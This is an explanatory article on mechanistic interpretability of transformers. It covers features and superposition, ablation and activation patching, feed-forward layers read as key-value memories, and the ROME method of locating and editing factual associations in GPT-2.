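# Intermediate-level descriptions of neural network computation: between circuits and algorithms

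## What an intermediate-level description is

An intermediate-level description of a neural network describes its computation in units larger than single weights or neurons but closer to the network than a full algorithm in human terms. Such descriptions belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that explains a network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. They are needed because of how networks are built. Developers choose an architecture, and an automatic training process then adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the outputs fit the training data. The finished weights specify the computation exactly, but someone who reads them learns almost nothing about how the network gets from a question to an answer. A summary in ordinary words is easy to follow but may describe the computation incorrectly.

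### A transformer's forward pass

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Given some text, a transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). One pass from input to output works as follows.

1. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, and the model swaps each token for a vector from a table that training has filled in. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 numbers and the table covers about 50,000 tokens.
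2. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position: the running vector to which every later layer adds its output.
3. An attention layer moves information between positions. It contains several heads. At each position a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from that position and every earlier one. The closer the match, the more of that position's value vector the head adds to the residual stream.
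4. A feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a popular visual course, describes the computation as essentially two matrix multiplications with a simple function in between. The first multiplication produces a set of hidden units, typically 1.5 to 4 times as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and the second turns their activations into a vector that the layer adds to the stream.
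5. Attention and feed-forward layers alternate, twelve times over in GPT-2 small. A last matrix turns the final vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities.

The difference between the two middle steps matters for nearly every description of a transformer. Feed-forward layers process information within a position, while attention layers conditionally move it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). If a fact depends on two words, such as a first name and a surname, attention must therefore bring them together before any feed-forward layer can act on the pair.

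### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, though some writers use the word for any single coordinate of any internal vector. Neurons are discrete and easy to list, so they seem natural parts to describe, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the units that interpretability researchers use, gives the hypothetical example of a neuron sensitive to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. An observer can learn very little from seeing such a neuron fire.

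The usual response is to look for features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. Its strength is a weighted sum over many neurons,

```
d = α·h₁ + β·h₂ + … + b
```

where h₁ and h₂ are neuron activations and the weights α, β and b stay fixed across inputs. Those weights are not part of the network. Somebody has to find them, usually by training a second model on the network's activations, and much of the later dispute about features starts from this point.

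The leading explanation for why a network spreads a property over many neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. For example, a two-dimensional space can store three features along directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When one feature is active, the dot product of the stored vector with each direction is 1 for the active feature and −0.5 for the other two, and setting negative values to zero removes the error. When two features are active together, the dot product for each of them is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore causes little error if features seldom occur together, and most properties of text are rare enough for that. But it makes single coordinates harder to interpret, because the first coordinate responds to all three features and looks polysemantic when inspected alone.

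It is less clear how firmly to believe this of large models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, treats superposition as a hypothesis supported by a toy model and calls for more work on the root causes of polysemantic neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) states without qualification that networks use superposition and counts it among the field's core challenges.

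A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. The components can be attention heads, neurons or features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature circuit as a directed graph that links the features causally responsible for an output.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing it or replacing its activation with something uninformative. The simplest method is to set the activation to zero. Mueller and colleagues point out that this is not very principled, because a neuron's usual activation may be far from zero and later layers may never have received such a value in training. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average activation over many inputs, and resampling ablation uses its activation on one randomly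 chosen input.

Activation patching is more pointed. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, stores an internal activation, and copies it into a run on a different prompt. With "The key" and "The keys" as the prompts, the copied activation can shift the model from "is" towards "are", and only components that carry grammatical number should have that effect. Researchers often report the result as an indirect effect:

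```
IE = m(run on x) − m(run on x with Z set to z′)
```

Here Z is the component, z′ the value copied in, and m any measured quantity, such as the probability of the correct word.

Ablation tests for anything the behaviour depends on, including parts of no general interest. For example, removing a neuron that responds to "dog" may lower the probability of "is" after "the dog" without revealing anything about grammar. Patching isolates one contrast, so it misses whatever that contrast does not vary. A small effect from disabling an attention head does not prove that the head was unused, because several groups have found that other heads compensate. Patching an entire layer at every position is uninformative because everything the later layers receive passes through that layer, so the result is the same as changing the prompt.

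### One behaviour at three grains

Take a model that receives "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and puts most of its probability on "basketball".

At the level of weights and neurons, the description is the list of multiplications and additions that turn those tokens into that score. Even GPT-2 small performs roughly a hundred million multiplications per token. A reader who carried them out could predict the output for any prompt, and the effect of any change to any weight, with no error beyond rounding. But the list contains no generalisations, so a reader who had worked through the calculation for Michael Jordan would have to start again for Babe Ruth.

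A lookup keyed on the name is an intermediate-level description of the same event. Early attention heads gather "Michael" at the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward layers at that position respond to the combination and add directions to the residual stream that represent facts about him, including his sport. Later heads move the sport to the end of the prompt, where it raises the score of "basketball". This description is not detailed enough to compute exact probabilities, and it does not specify which neurons do the matching or how many are involved. But it supports predictions that nobody could make by inspecting the weights. Patching in the vector from the last token of "Babe Ruth" at the right depth should change the answer to "baseball", and disabling the early feed-forward layers at the name should remove the answer. Such predictions hold only partly in trained models.

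An algorithm in words is shorter still: identify the person, retrieve the person's sport, and output it. This covers thousands of athletes and any phrasing of the question, and it may be the best of the three for someone who only wants to know what the model will answer. But it is equally true of a clerk looking up athletes in a sports almanac, so it doesn't help predict the effect of damaging layer 5 or the errors to expect when two athletes share a surname.

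### Marr's levels and Carandini's middle

The idea that one system needs several descriptions came to machine learning from the study of the brain. The vision neuroscientist David Marr argued in a 1982 book that an information-processing system needs to be analyzed at three levels. The computational level states what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level states how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what procedure turns one into the other. The implementational level states how physical parts carry out that procedure. For example, a cash register's computational task is addition. Its algorithm may be to add decimal numbers digit by digit, carrying when needed, and its implementation may be toothed wheels or a chip.

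A transformer's weights are roughly its implementation, and "retrieve the person's sport" is an algorithm. The description of a lookup keyed on the name fits neither level well. It is algorithmic because it specifies an operation, but it also assigns that operation to particular layers and positions, which Marr's algorithmic level leaves open.

Matteo Carandini, also a neuroscientist, argued for a similar middle level in "From circuits to behavior: a bridge too far?", a short 2012 article in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to *Big ideas*, a commentary that quotes the article at length, Carandini held that the step from physical descriptions of neural circuits to large-scale behaviour is too large to take at once, and that neuroscience should concentrate on the computations in between. His examples include linear filtering, thresholding, coincidence detection and normalisation, which divides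 a neuron's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours. He compared the brain to a computer, in which algorithms, programming languages and operating systems connect the hardware to the software that the user sees. Neither the hardware nor that software explains what the machine does.

Others have asked for much the same. *Grounding Mental Representations in a Virtual Multi-Level Functional Framework* supports a "middle-out" approach and says that mechanism must be mapped to behaviour in algorithmic terms, not merely correlated with it. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a perspective article in *Neuron*, gives a reason the gap between mechanism and behaviour is hard to close from either end. Different circuit configurations can produce the same behaviour, and the same pattern of neural activity can serve two different behaviours.

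Carandini proposed recording many neurons at once, in several brain regions, during a well-defined behaviour. The commentary expresses doubt about this, partly because electrode arrays sample so few of the neurons. Researchers who study artificial networks can read every weight, record every activation and overwrite any part of the computation as often as they like. The gap between weights and behaviour still remains, so better instruments alone were probably never going to close it.

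### Whether the units exist

An intermediate-level description needs units, and the units a researcher picks may not correspond to anything in the network. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* has a section on this problem, which mostly cites past choices that failed. Early methods approximated a network near a given input by a linear function, but later work proved that popular methods of this type can do no better than random guessing at inferring what a model will do. Researchers who studied single neurons assumed that neurons specialise, but many do not. Linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations, sometimes rely on spurious patterns in their own training data. According to the survey, the same doubt applies to circuits, because it is uncertain how far networks contain separate subnetworks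 for separate tasks.

Human concepts may also be the wrong vocabulary. The same survey describes work on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in which researchers extracted chess concepts that do not appear in human games. Expert players could understand these concepts but struggled with those that conflicted with accepted ideas of good play. Researchers looking only for known chess ideas would have missed these concepts.

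A milder case comes from a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers first supposed that it represents each square as black or white. A later study found that it represents each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the representation switches every turn. The first description was right that the model represents the state of the board but wrong about which variable it uses.

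Mueller and colleagues think the best unit depends on the purpose. They judge units by how few of them an explanation needs, how widely it holds, how little else it captures, how well it matches the model and, when the aim is to explain, how easily people can understand it. Whole layers are few and easy to search, but too coarse to explain much. Neurons and attention heads are finer but still polysemantic. Directions and subspaces are the most readable and selective units, but also the most likely to be artefacts, because the optimisation that finds them can learn a concept the model lacks. To explain a behaviour without a prior hypothesis, they would start from directions found by an unsupervised method. To test an existing hypothesis, they prefer subspaces of several dimensions. Heads or layers may be enough for merely locating a behaviour.

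The survey calls layers and neurons faithful to the model's computation by definition, since they are native parts of the model. This is true of the units themselves, but a claim about what a unit does, such as that a neuron detects animal names, can still be false. Directions have the further problem that some properties may not be single directions. Models encode the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, which a method that looks for one direction per concept cannot easily capture.

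### Faithful and plausible

A description is plausible if it convinces a reader who knows the subject, and faithful if it matches what the network computes inside, including under intervention. People tend to notice only plausibility, which has misled interpretability researchers before. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes how methods became widely used because of persuasive case studies and then failed basic tests of usefulness. In one recent case, researchers had GPT-4 label what individual neurons respond to, but a follow-up study found that the labels had high error rates and did not faithfully explain the model's behaviour.

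3Blue1Brown works through how a feed-forward block could store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. The example shows that such a mechanism is possible but leaves open whether any trained model uses it. A similar question arises when researchers replace part of a network with something easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) trains a more interpretable component to approximate a model's feed-forward layers, substitutes it for them, and traces the computation through the result. The resulting graph directly describes the substitute, and researchers need separate evidence to show how well it describes the original model.

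Matching the model's outputs is not enough to show that a description is correct. For example, in one account, the model retrieves the sport at the name and then carries it to the end of the prompt. In a rival account, the model carries the name to the end and retrieves the sport there. Both predict "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "baseball" for Babe Ruth, and testing more athletes would not separate them. Disabling the feed-forward layers at the last position only can distinguish the two accounts, because the model should still answer correctly if retrieval happens at the name, but not if it happens at the end. The theory of causal abstraction makes this kind of test exact.

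A description can be faithful without being complete. The lookup account doesn't specify which neurons do the matching, so finding out which ones do cannot refute it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* argues that anyone who hopes to catch the worst outcomes needs to measure faithfulness in the worst case, not just on average, using models deliberately optimised to misbehave, because a description can hold on nearly all ordinary prompts and fail on the few that matter.

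## Feed-forward layers read as key-value memories

In the lookup account of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", feed-forward layers match a name and then add facts about the person. In the key-value reading, the first weight matrix of each feed-forward layer does the matching and the second does the adding. Whether this is right matters because feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Each layer has 8d² feed-forward weights and 4d² attention weights, where d is the width of the residual stream.

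### A sum over neurons

Leaving out bias terms, a standard feed-forward layer computes

```
FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V
```

Here x is the input vector at one token position. K and V are weight matrices with one row per hidden neuron and d columns. f is a non-linearity that acts on each number separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

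The product x·Kᵀ is a list of dot products, one for each neuron, between x and the rows of K. Write kᵢ for row i of K, vᵢ for row i of V, and mᵢ for f(x·kᵢ). Multiplying the list of m's by V scales each row of V by its own m and adds up the results:

```
FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ
```

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call kᵢ a key, vᵢ a value and mᵢ a memory coefficient. A key and its value together make one memory cell, so each cell is a neuron. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its twelve layers, or 36,864 cells in total. Training fixes these keys and values, whereas an attention head computes its own from the tokens in each prompt.

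The sum still holds when the layer has bias terms. A neuron's bias shifts the point at which it starts to fire, and the output bias adds one constant vector. The sum also stays exact under ablation, because setting neuron i's activation to zero removes only mᵢvᵢ from the layer's output.

### The missing normalisation

The word "memory" comes from an earlier kind of network. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, built a model that answers questions about short stories, such as where Sam left the apple. It stores each sentence as two vectors, one for matching and one for output. The network compares a question vector u with every matching vector kᵢ and returns a weighted average of the output vectors vᵢ:

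```
pᵢ = exp(u·kᵢ) / (exp(u·k₁) + … + exp(u·kₙ))
output = p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ
```

The two computations have the same form, except that the 2015 network uses a softmax to compute pᵢ where the feed-forward layer uses f. Geva and colleagues call this the only difference between them. But the 2015 network also fills its memory from the story it is given, while a feed-forward layer has only its trained weights.

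Softmax coefficients are positive and sum to one, so a larger coefficient for one memory leaves less for the others, and the network always returns a weighted average of its values, even when no key matches the input well. ReLU coefficients are independent of each other. Hundreds of memories can be active at full strength, or none, in which case the layer adds nothing. Without biases, doubling the input to a ReLU layer doubles the output, whereas a softmax memory still returns a weighted average.

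The comparison between feed-forward layers and key-value memories is older than the studies that made it popular. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) credit it to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) used the idea to design a model without feed-forward layers. Each attention layer instead has a set of trained key-value pairs, which compete with the tokens of the prompt in a single softmax. On a character-level Wikipedia benchmark, the 114-million-parameter model performed as well as a 209-million-parameter transformer. Without the trained pairs, it did poorly.

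That result is less informative about ordinary transformers than it looks. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues kept the feed-forward layers separate and only swapped ReLU for softmax, the model did worse than the merged design, so the choice of whether to normalise matters. Also, the fact that a network works when rebuilt as a memory doesn't show what an ordinary feed-forward layer has stored.

### A worked example

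Suppose a layer has two-dimensional vectors, three cells and a ReLU activation, and its input is x = (1, 1). The vocabulary has three tokens with output embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.8). A token's score for a given vector is the dot product of its embedding with that vector.

| Cell | Key | x·k | Coefficient | Value | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
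| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer output | | | | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Cell 1 favours A and cell 2 favours B. Cell 3 is inactive, so its value doesn't matter. But the layer's output favours C, with a probability of 48% against 26% each for A and B, because C ranks second in both active cells and their contributions to it add up. Someone who inspected the active cells one at a time would correctly identify what each one favours, but would wrongly conclude that the layer had recalled A and B.

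If softmax replaced ReLU, the coefficients would be about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Cell 3 would contribute a little even though its key vector points away from the input.

### What is exact and what is a claim

The sum over cells holds for every feed-forward layer, including an untrained one with random weights, so it is not evidence that a layer stores anything. "This key detects time ranges" and "this value promotes names of drinks" are claims about a particular trained network, and they can be false even though the sum holds.

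A network can even have several exact key-value readings. Irie and colleagues work out another one for any single linear layer, meaning a multiplication by one weight matrix W. Gradient descent changes W by adding the product of an error signal eₜ and an input xₜ for each training example. The layer's output on a new input x is therefore

```
W·x = W₀·x + (x₁·x)e₁ + (x₂·x)e₂ + … 
```

where W₀ is the matrix before training. Here the keys are the training inputs and the values are the error signals, so the "memory" contains everything the layer ever trained on. They also note that such rewritings are not unique, since the same matrix can be split into products in many ways.

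The choice of units is narrower inside a feed-forward layer, because the non-linearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons the natural units. In a ReLU layer, however, doubling a key and halving its value leaves the output unchanged, so a large coefficient means little unless we also know the length of the value vector it multiplies.

### What makes a key fire

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 cells, for a total of 65,536. They picked ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in all, and computed each key's memory coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training set. For each key, they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and classed each pattern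 as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. One key in the first layer fired most strongly on prefixes that end in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards, where one key responded to the start of a time range and another to text about television shows. An automated check on 1,600 keys gave consistent results. Removing the last token of a prefix affected the coefficient more than removing the first. This effect was weaker in the upper layers, which is consistent with those keys depending less on the final word.

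The paper prints one annotation in full, for a key in layer 5. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end in "press", and one more is about news. The word has different meanings across the 21: players press a button, a baseball award comes from the press, and a wrestler performs a gorilla press. "Ends with the word 'press'" is a good label for these 21. But two of the remaining three prefixes end in "switched". The students left those two without a label, and it isn't obvious why a detector for "press" would respond to them.

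The top 25 prefixes are also a tiny and unusual sample of the inputs that activate a key. In the same model, a typical input activates 10% to 50% of the cells in a layer, so an average cell must be active on the same share of inputs, or at least ten million prefixes in a corpus of this size. A label based on the top 25 describes the cell's strongest activations and may not fit the moderate ones, which make up most of its activity.

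The students also checked only that the inputs strongly activating a key share a pattern, not that inputs with the pattern strongly activate the key. A key labeled "television shows" could remain inactive on most text about television, and this experiment would not reveal it.

Even if a label perfectly predicts when a unit fires, the firing may not affect the model's output. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a later layer may cancel what a strongly active unit adds. They treat high activation as a first screen before ablation or patching.

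Some of the 3.6 patterns per key are probably variations on one theme, as with "press" and news. But a polysemantic key is a problem for the memory reading, because each key has only one value. If a cell fires on both weather reports and cricket scores, the layer adds the same vector for each, and that vector can hardly promote the right continuation for both. Other cells would have to correct it, and the meaningful unit would then be a combination of cells, such as a feature.

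### Reading values through the output vocabulary

A value has as many numbers as the residual stream, and the model already owns a matrix that turns a residual stream vector into a score for each token. Geva and colleagues applied this output embedding matrix, E, directly to each value:

```
pᵢ = softmax(vᵢ·E)
```

The result is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. It doesn't include the memory coefficient, but a positive coefficient only makes the distribution more or less peaked and doesn't change the order of the tokens.

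If a cell is a memory in the full sense, its value should predict what tends to follow the pattern its key detects. To test this, the researchers took the prefix that most activated each key and compared the next token in the text with the value's top token. The two matched in almost no cells in layers 1 to 10. The share of matching cells rose from layer 11 and reached 3.5%.

Random guessing from a vocabulary of about 270,000 words would succeed 0.0004% of the time, so 3.5% is far above chance, but more than 96% of cells still failed the test in the best layer. The test is strict because it uses one prefix and one token, and the correct token tended to rank higher in the upper layers even where it wasn't first. The researchers also looked at the 100 values with the most confident top predictions. For 46 of them, at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes continued with the predicted token.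 A few of these cells look like clear examples of key-value memories. In one, the value's top prediction is "part", the key fires on phrases such as "owing in large", and 92% of the key's top 50 prefixes continued with "part".

The near-zero agreement in the lower layers is harder to interpret. Values there may be unrelated to the next token, or they may be related to it but in a different coordinate system from E's. The method assumes that all layers share the output embedding space, an assumption the researchers themselves call naive. In the worked example, if later layers swapped the two coordinates before the output, the method would still read the value (1, 0) as A, but the value would raise B.

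Even with a shared space, the projection captures only a vector's direct contribution to the output. A vector that layer 3 of a 16-layer model adds to the residual stream also feeds into the thirteen later layers, and what they add in response may matter more.

A follow-up study looked for something broader than the next token. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, start from the effect of a single cell on the probability of a token w with output embedding e_w:

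```
p(w | x + mᵢvᵢ)  ∝  exp(x·e_w) · exp(mᵢ·(vᵢ·e_w))
```

Each active cell thus scales a token's unnormalised probability. The weights alone determine vᵢ·e_w, so one can rank the whole vocabulary for each value without running the model on any text. The derivation omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that GPT-2 applies, but the researchers report that their findings still hold when it is included.

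They ranked the vocabulary for ten random values per layer in the same 16-layer Wikipedia model and in GPT-2 small, and asked graduate students to find concepts among the top 30 tokens for each. The top tokens for one value in GPT-2 small, for example, include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The students assigned 55.1% of the top tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2.

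As a control, the researchers also annotated random vectors with the same mean and spread, and found concepts for 22.7% and 16% of the tokens. People evidently see patterns in noise fairly often, so the raw figures overstate how much the values encode. The ratio is higher for semantic concepts in GPT-2, at 24.9% of tokens against 4% for random vectors. The researchers think they undercounted, since many tokens are rare words or fragments, and each vector took 8.5 minutes to annotate. Still, they found no concept for nearly two-thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2.

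Readable values appeared in every layer. This is some evidence for a shared embedding space, because values in early layers would be unlikely to produce a coherent list of drinks through E if those layers used unrelated coordinates. But a coherent list doesn't prove that the value works by promoting those words.

The researchers tested this by intervening on ten values in GPT-2 whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank". They set the values' coefficients to 3, which is high for this model. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3. When an automatic toxicity scorer chose the ten values instead, the share fell only to 52.7%, so reading the tokens by eye helped. This is causal evidence that some values do what their top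 tokens suggest when their coefficients are set high. It is weaker evidence of what those values do in ordinary use. Other researchers have used the key-value memory interpretation to locate and edit individual facts.

### How the cells combine

In the worked example, no active cell favours the token that wins, and this is the usual case. Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 random prefixes from held-out text through the Wikipedia model and compared each layer's top token with the top tokens of all its cells. In every layer, the layer's top token matched none of the cells' top tokens at least about 68% of the time. When a cell did match, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Lookup from a single cell seems to occur mostly in easy predictions.

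A description that names only a layer's ten most active cells also leaves out most of what the layer adds, at least in two newer models. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, kept only the ten largest activations in a middle layer and set the rest to zero. Those ten explained 16% of the variance of the layer's output in Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 cells in that layer, and 24% in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

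The 2022 study found that a feed-forward layer's full output is harder to interpret than the individual values summed to produce it. When Geva and colleagues projected whole layer outputs onto the vocabulary and set aside function words and punctuation, students could assign only 19.7% of top tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2, no better than for random vectors. The researchers take this as a reason to study single values. But later layers receive the sum, so the result could equally mean that labels on single values describe pieces the network never uses separately. The researchers acknowledge that combinations of values may have meanings of their own.

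The residual stream also adds up the outputs of successive layers. In about a third of cases, its top token in the bottom few layers is already the model's final answer. Most feed-forward layers leave the top token unchanged. When it does change, the new top token is usually a compromise that neither the residual stream nor the feed-forward layer ranked first. Among 100 such changes in the last layer, 34 were to a related word, such as from "later" to "earlier", and 66 were to a distant one, such as from "people" to "same".

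In the first study, Geva and colleagues guessed from this that feed-forward layers might veto the leading token. Their follow-up gives more support to promotion. They took the ten cells in each layer with the largest contributions, measured as the size of the coefficient times the length of the value, and examined the scores these cells gave to particular tokens. In a 24-layer GPT-2, tokens that rose to first place and stayed there received a mean score of 1.3 and a maximum of 8.5. Leading tokens that fell back received a mean of 0.1 and a maximum of 4.0. If the cells were vetoing those tokens, the mean should be clearly negative. Leading tokens therefore mostly lose first place because other tokens overtake them, as C overtakes A and B in the worked example without any cell lowering either. The last few layers are an exception, since a small group of cells there sharply lowers the leading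 token's score.

### Gated layers

Many current models use a different feed-forward layer, with three weight matrices instead of two. In the common SwiGLU version, each neuron has a gate vector gᵢ, an input vector uᵢ and a value vᵢ, and its coefficient is a product:

```
mᵢ = SiLU(x·gᵢ) · (x·uᵢ),   where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)
```

SiLU is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The layer's output is still the sum of mᵢvᵢ over all neurons, so the decomposition is exact and one can project the values onto the vocabulary as before.

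In gated layers, "key" no longer has a clear meaning. Zhang and colleagues use it for the matrix of input vectors and put the gate inside the non-linearity, while Ye and colleagues use it for the matrix inside the non-linearity and call the other one the gating matrix. Neither usage captures what a neuron does, because its coefficient depends jointly on its vectors from both matrices.

For example, let g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). The input (1, 1) gives a coefficient of SiLU(1) × 1, or about 0.73, and the input (1, −1) gives about −0.73. If the neuron's value promotes "coffee" and "tea", the first input makes these words more likely and the second makes them less likely, although both open the gate equally. The input (−1, −1) points away from both vectors but gives a small positive coefficient of about 0.27. A ReLU neuron's coefficient is never negative, and it is zero when the input points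 away from the key. The smooth non-linearity in GPT-2 allows coefficients only slightly below zero.

Collecting the inputs with the highest coefficients therefore shows at most half of a gated neuron's behaviour. A complete label would also need to cover the strongly negative inputs and indicate whether the neuron raises or lowers the logits of the value's tokens.

Ye and colleagues examined 50 random neurons from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, using the ten texts that activated each neuron most among those with positive coefficients. The annotator, one of the authors, judged that six neurons responded to surface features such as a particular word, eight to broader concepts, and 36 to no clear pattern. In the Wikipedia model, every key had a pattern. The difference cannot all be attributed to gating, because the earlier students had 25 prefixes from the model's own training data and needed a pattern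 in only three of them, which is a much easier standard to meet. The same annotator also found no clear pattern in 35 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to produce readable units, so the low number of clear patterns is not specific to neurons.

Ye and colleagues also report an automatic test in which a language model summarises the texts that activate a neuron, then uses the summary to predict whether the neuron will fire on new texts. Neurons scored 0.71 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.75 in Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 is perfect. Neurons in randomly initialised versions of the two models scored 0.68 and 0.66. Most of each score therefore comes from regularities in text that almost any direction would pick up, and only the remaining 0.03 or so in Gemma and 0.09 or so in Llama could reflect patterns learned in training.

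## Factual recall as a lookup, and where that account fails

A single neuron seldom determines what a feed-forward layer contributes, but a layer could still store facts in patterns of activity across all its neurons. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed that layers store facts this way, as key-value pairs, and used this idea to edit individual facts in a model, such as changing the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. They worked mostly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

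### A key made of many neurons

Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix alone as the memory. Their key k is the whole list of neuron activations at one token position, in other words all the memory coefficients m₁ to mₙ taken together. Their value v is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream in response:

```
v = W·k
```

W is the second weight matrix, written with one column per neuron.

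A single neuron's key is its row of the first matrix. It can be read directly from the weights and has as many numbers as the residual stream (1,600 in GPT-2 XL). The new kind of key has one number per neuron (6,400 in GPT-2 XL) and exists only while the model is processing text. Two names can activate many of the same neurons and still have different keys, so no neuron needs a meaning of its own. A layer with n neurons can store n memories (key-value pairs) exactly if their keys are linearly independent, and more than n if some error is acceptable.

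Like the sum over neurons, this equation holds even for an untrained layer. The claim about trained networks is that the names of people and things produce usable keys, and that the vectors these keys retrieve carry facts about those people and things.

### The edit formula

Suppose the layer already stores many key-value pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the corresponding columns of V. The aim is to add a new pair, k\* and v\*, while disturbing the others as little as possible.

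1. Assume that the present W is the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs, so it minimises the total squared error ‖W·K − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives W·K·Kᵀ = V·Kᵀ.
2. The edited matrix Ŵ should minimise the same error but must also satisfy Ŵ·k\* = v\* exactly. Enforcing this with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector Λ, changes the condition to Ŵ·K·Kᵀ = V·Kᵀ + Λ·k\*ᵀ.
3. Subtract the first condition from the second and write C for K·Kᵀ. V drops out, leaving Ŵ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.
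4. Put this into Ŵ·k\* = v\* and solve for Λ.

```
Ŵ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ
Λ = (v* − W·k*) / (k*ᵀ·C⁻¹·k*)
```

The formula doesn't require the individual stored pairs, only C, which records how strongly the neurons fire together. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. The assumption in step 1 is an idealisation, because training minimises the error in predicting tokens and never fits W to a list of pairs.

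The added matrix is the product of a column and a row. Such a matrix is called rank-one, which is why the method is named Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this form can be used to identify the edited layer.

For any other key k, the edit shifts the layer's output by (v\* − W·k\*) times the fraction

```
(k*ᵀ·C⁻¹·k) / (k*ᵀ·C⁻¹·k*)
```

In an example with three neurons, the edited subject has key k\* = (1, 1, 0) and an unrelated subject has key k = (0, 1, 1). If C is the identity matrix, the fraction is 1/2, and the unrelated subject receives half of the edit because the two keys share the second neuron. If the second neuron is much more active than the others, so that C is diagonal with entries 1, 9 and 1, the fraction falls to 1/10 because C⁻¹ moves the edit away from neurons that many inputs activate.

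### Choosing what to write and where

To obtain k\*, Meng and colleagues run the model on the subject's name preceded by each of 50 short random texts and average the activations at the name's last token. To obtain v\*, they use a gradient search for a vector that makes the model predict the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "[subject] is a". Because the search runs through all the later layers, it can find a vector that produces the new answer even if the chosen layer does not normally supply the fact.

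They chose the layer using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and ran each prompt three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, and the average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. In the third, they kept the noise but restored selected activations to their values from the first run. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers in the middle of the network, at the subject's last token, recovered 6.6 percentage points, just over a third of the loss. Restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered 1.6 points, though attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

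Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers add the subject's properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the last position. But in their traces, restoring the output of a single feed-forward layer had almost no effect, so the information builds up over several layers. In some prompts, the last token of the subject's name also hardly matters. For "Windows Media Player", the first word triggers the recall of Microsoft.

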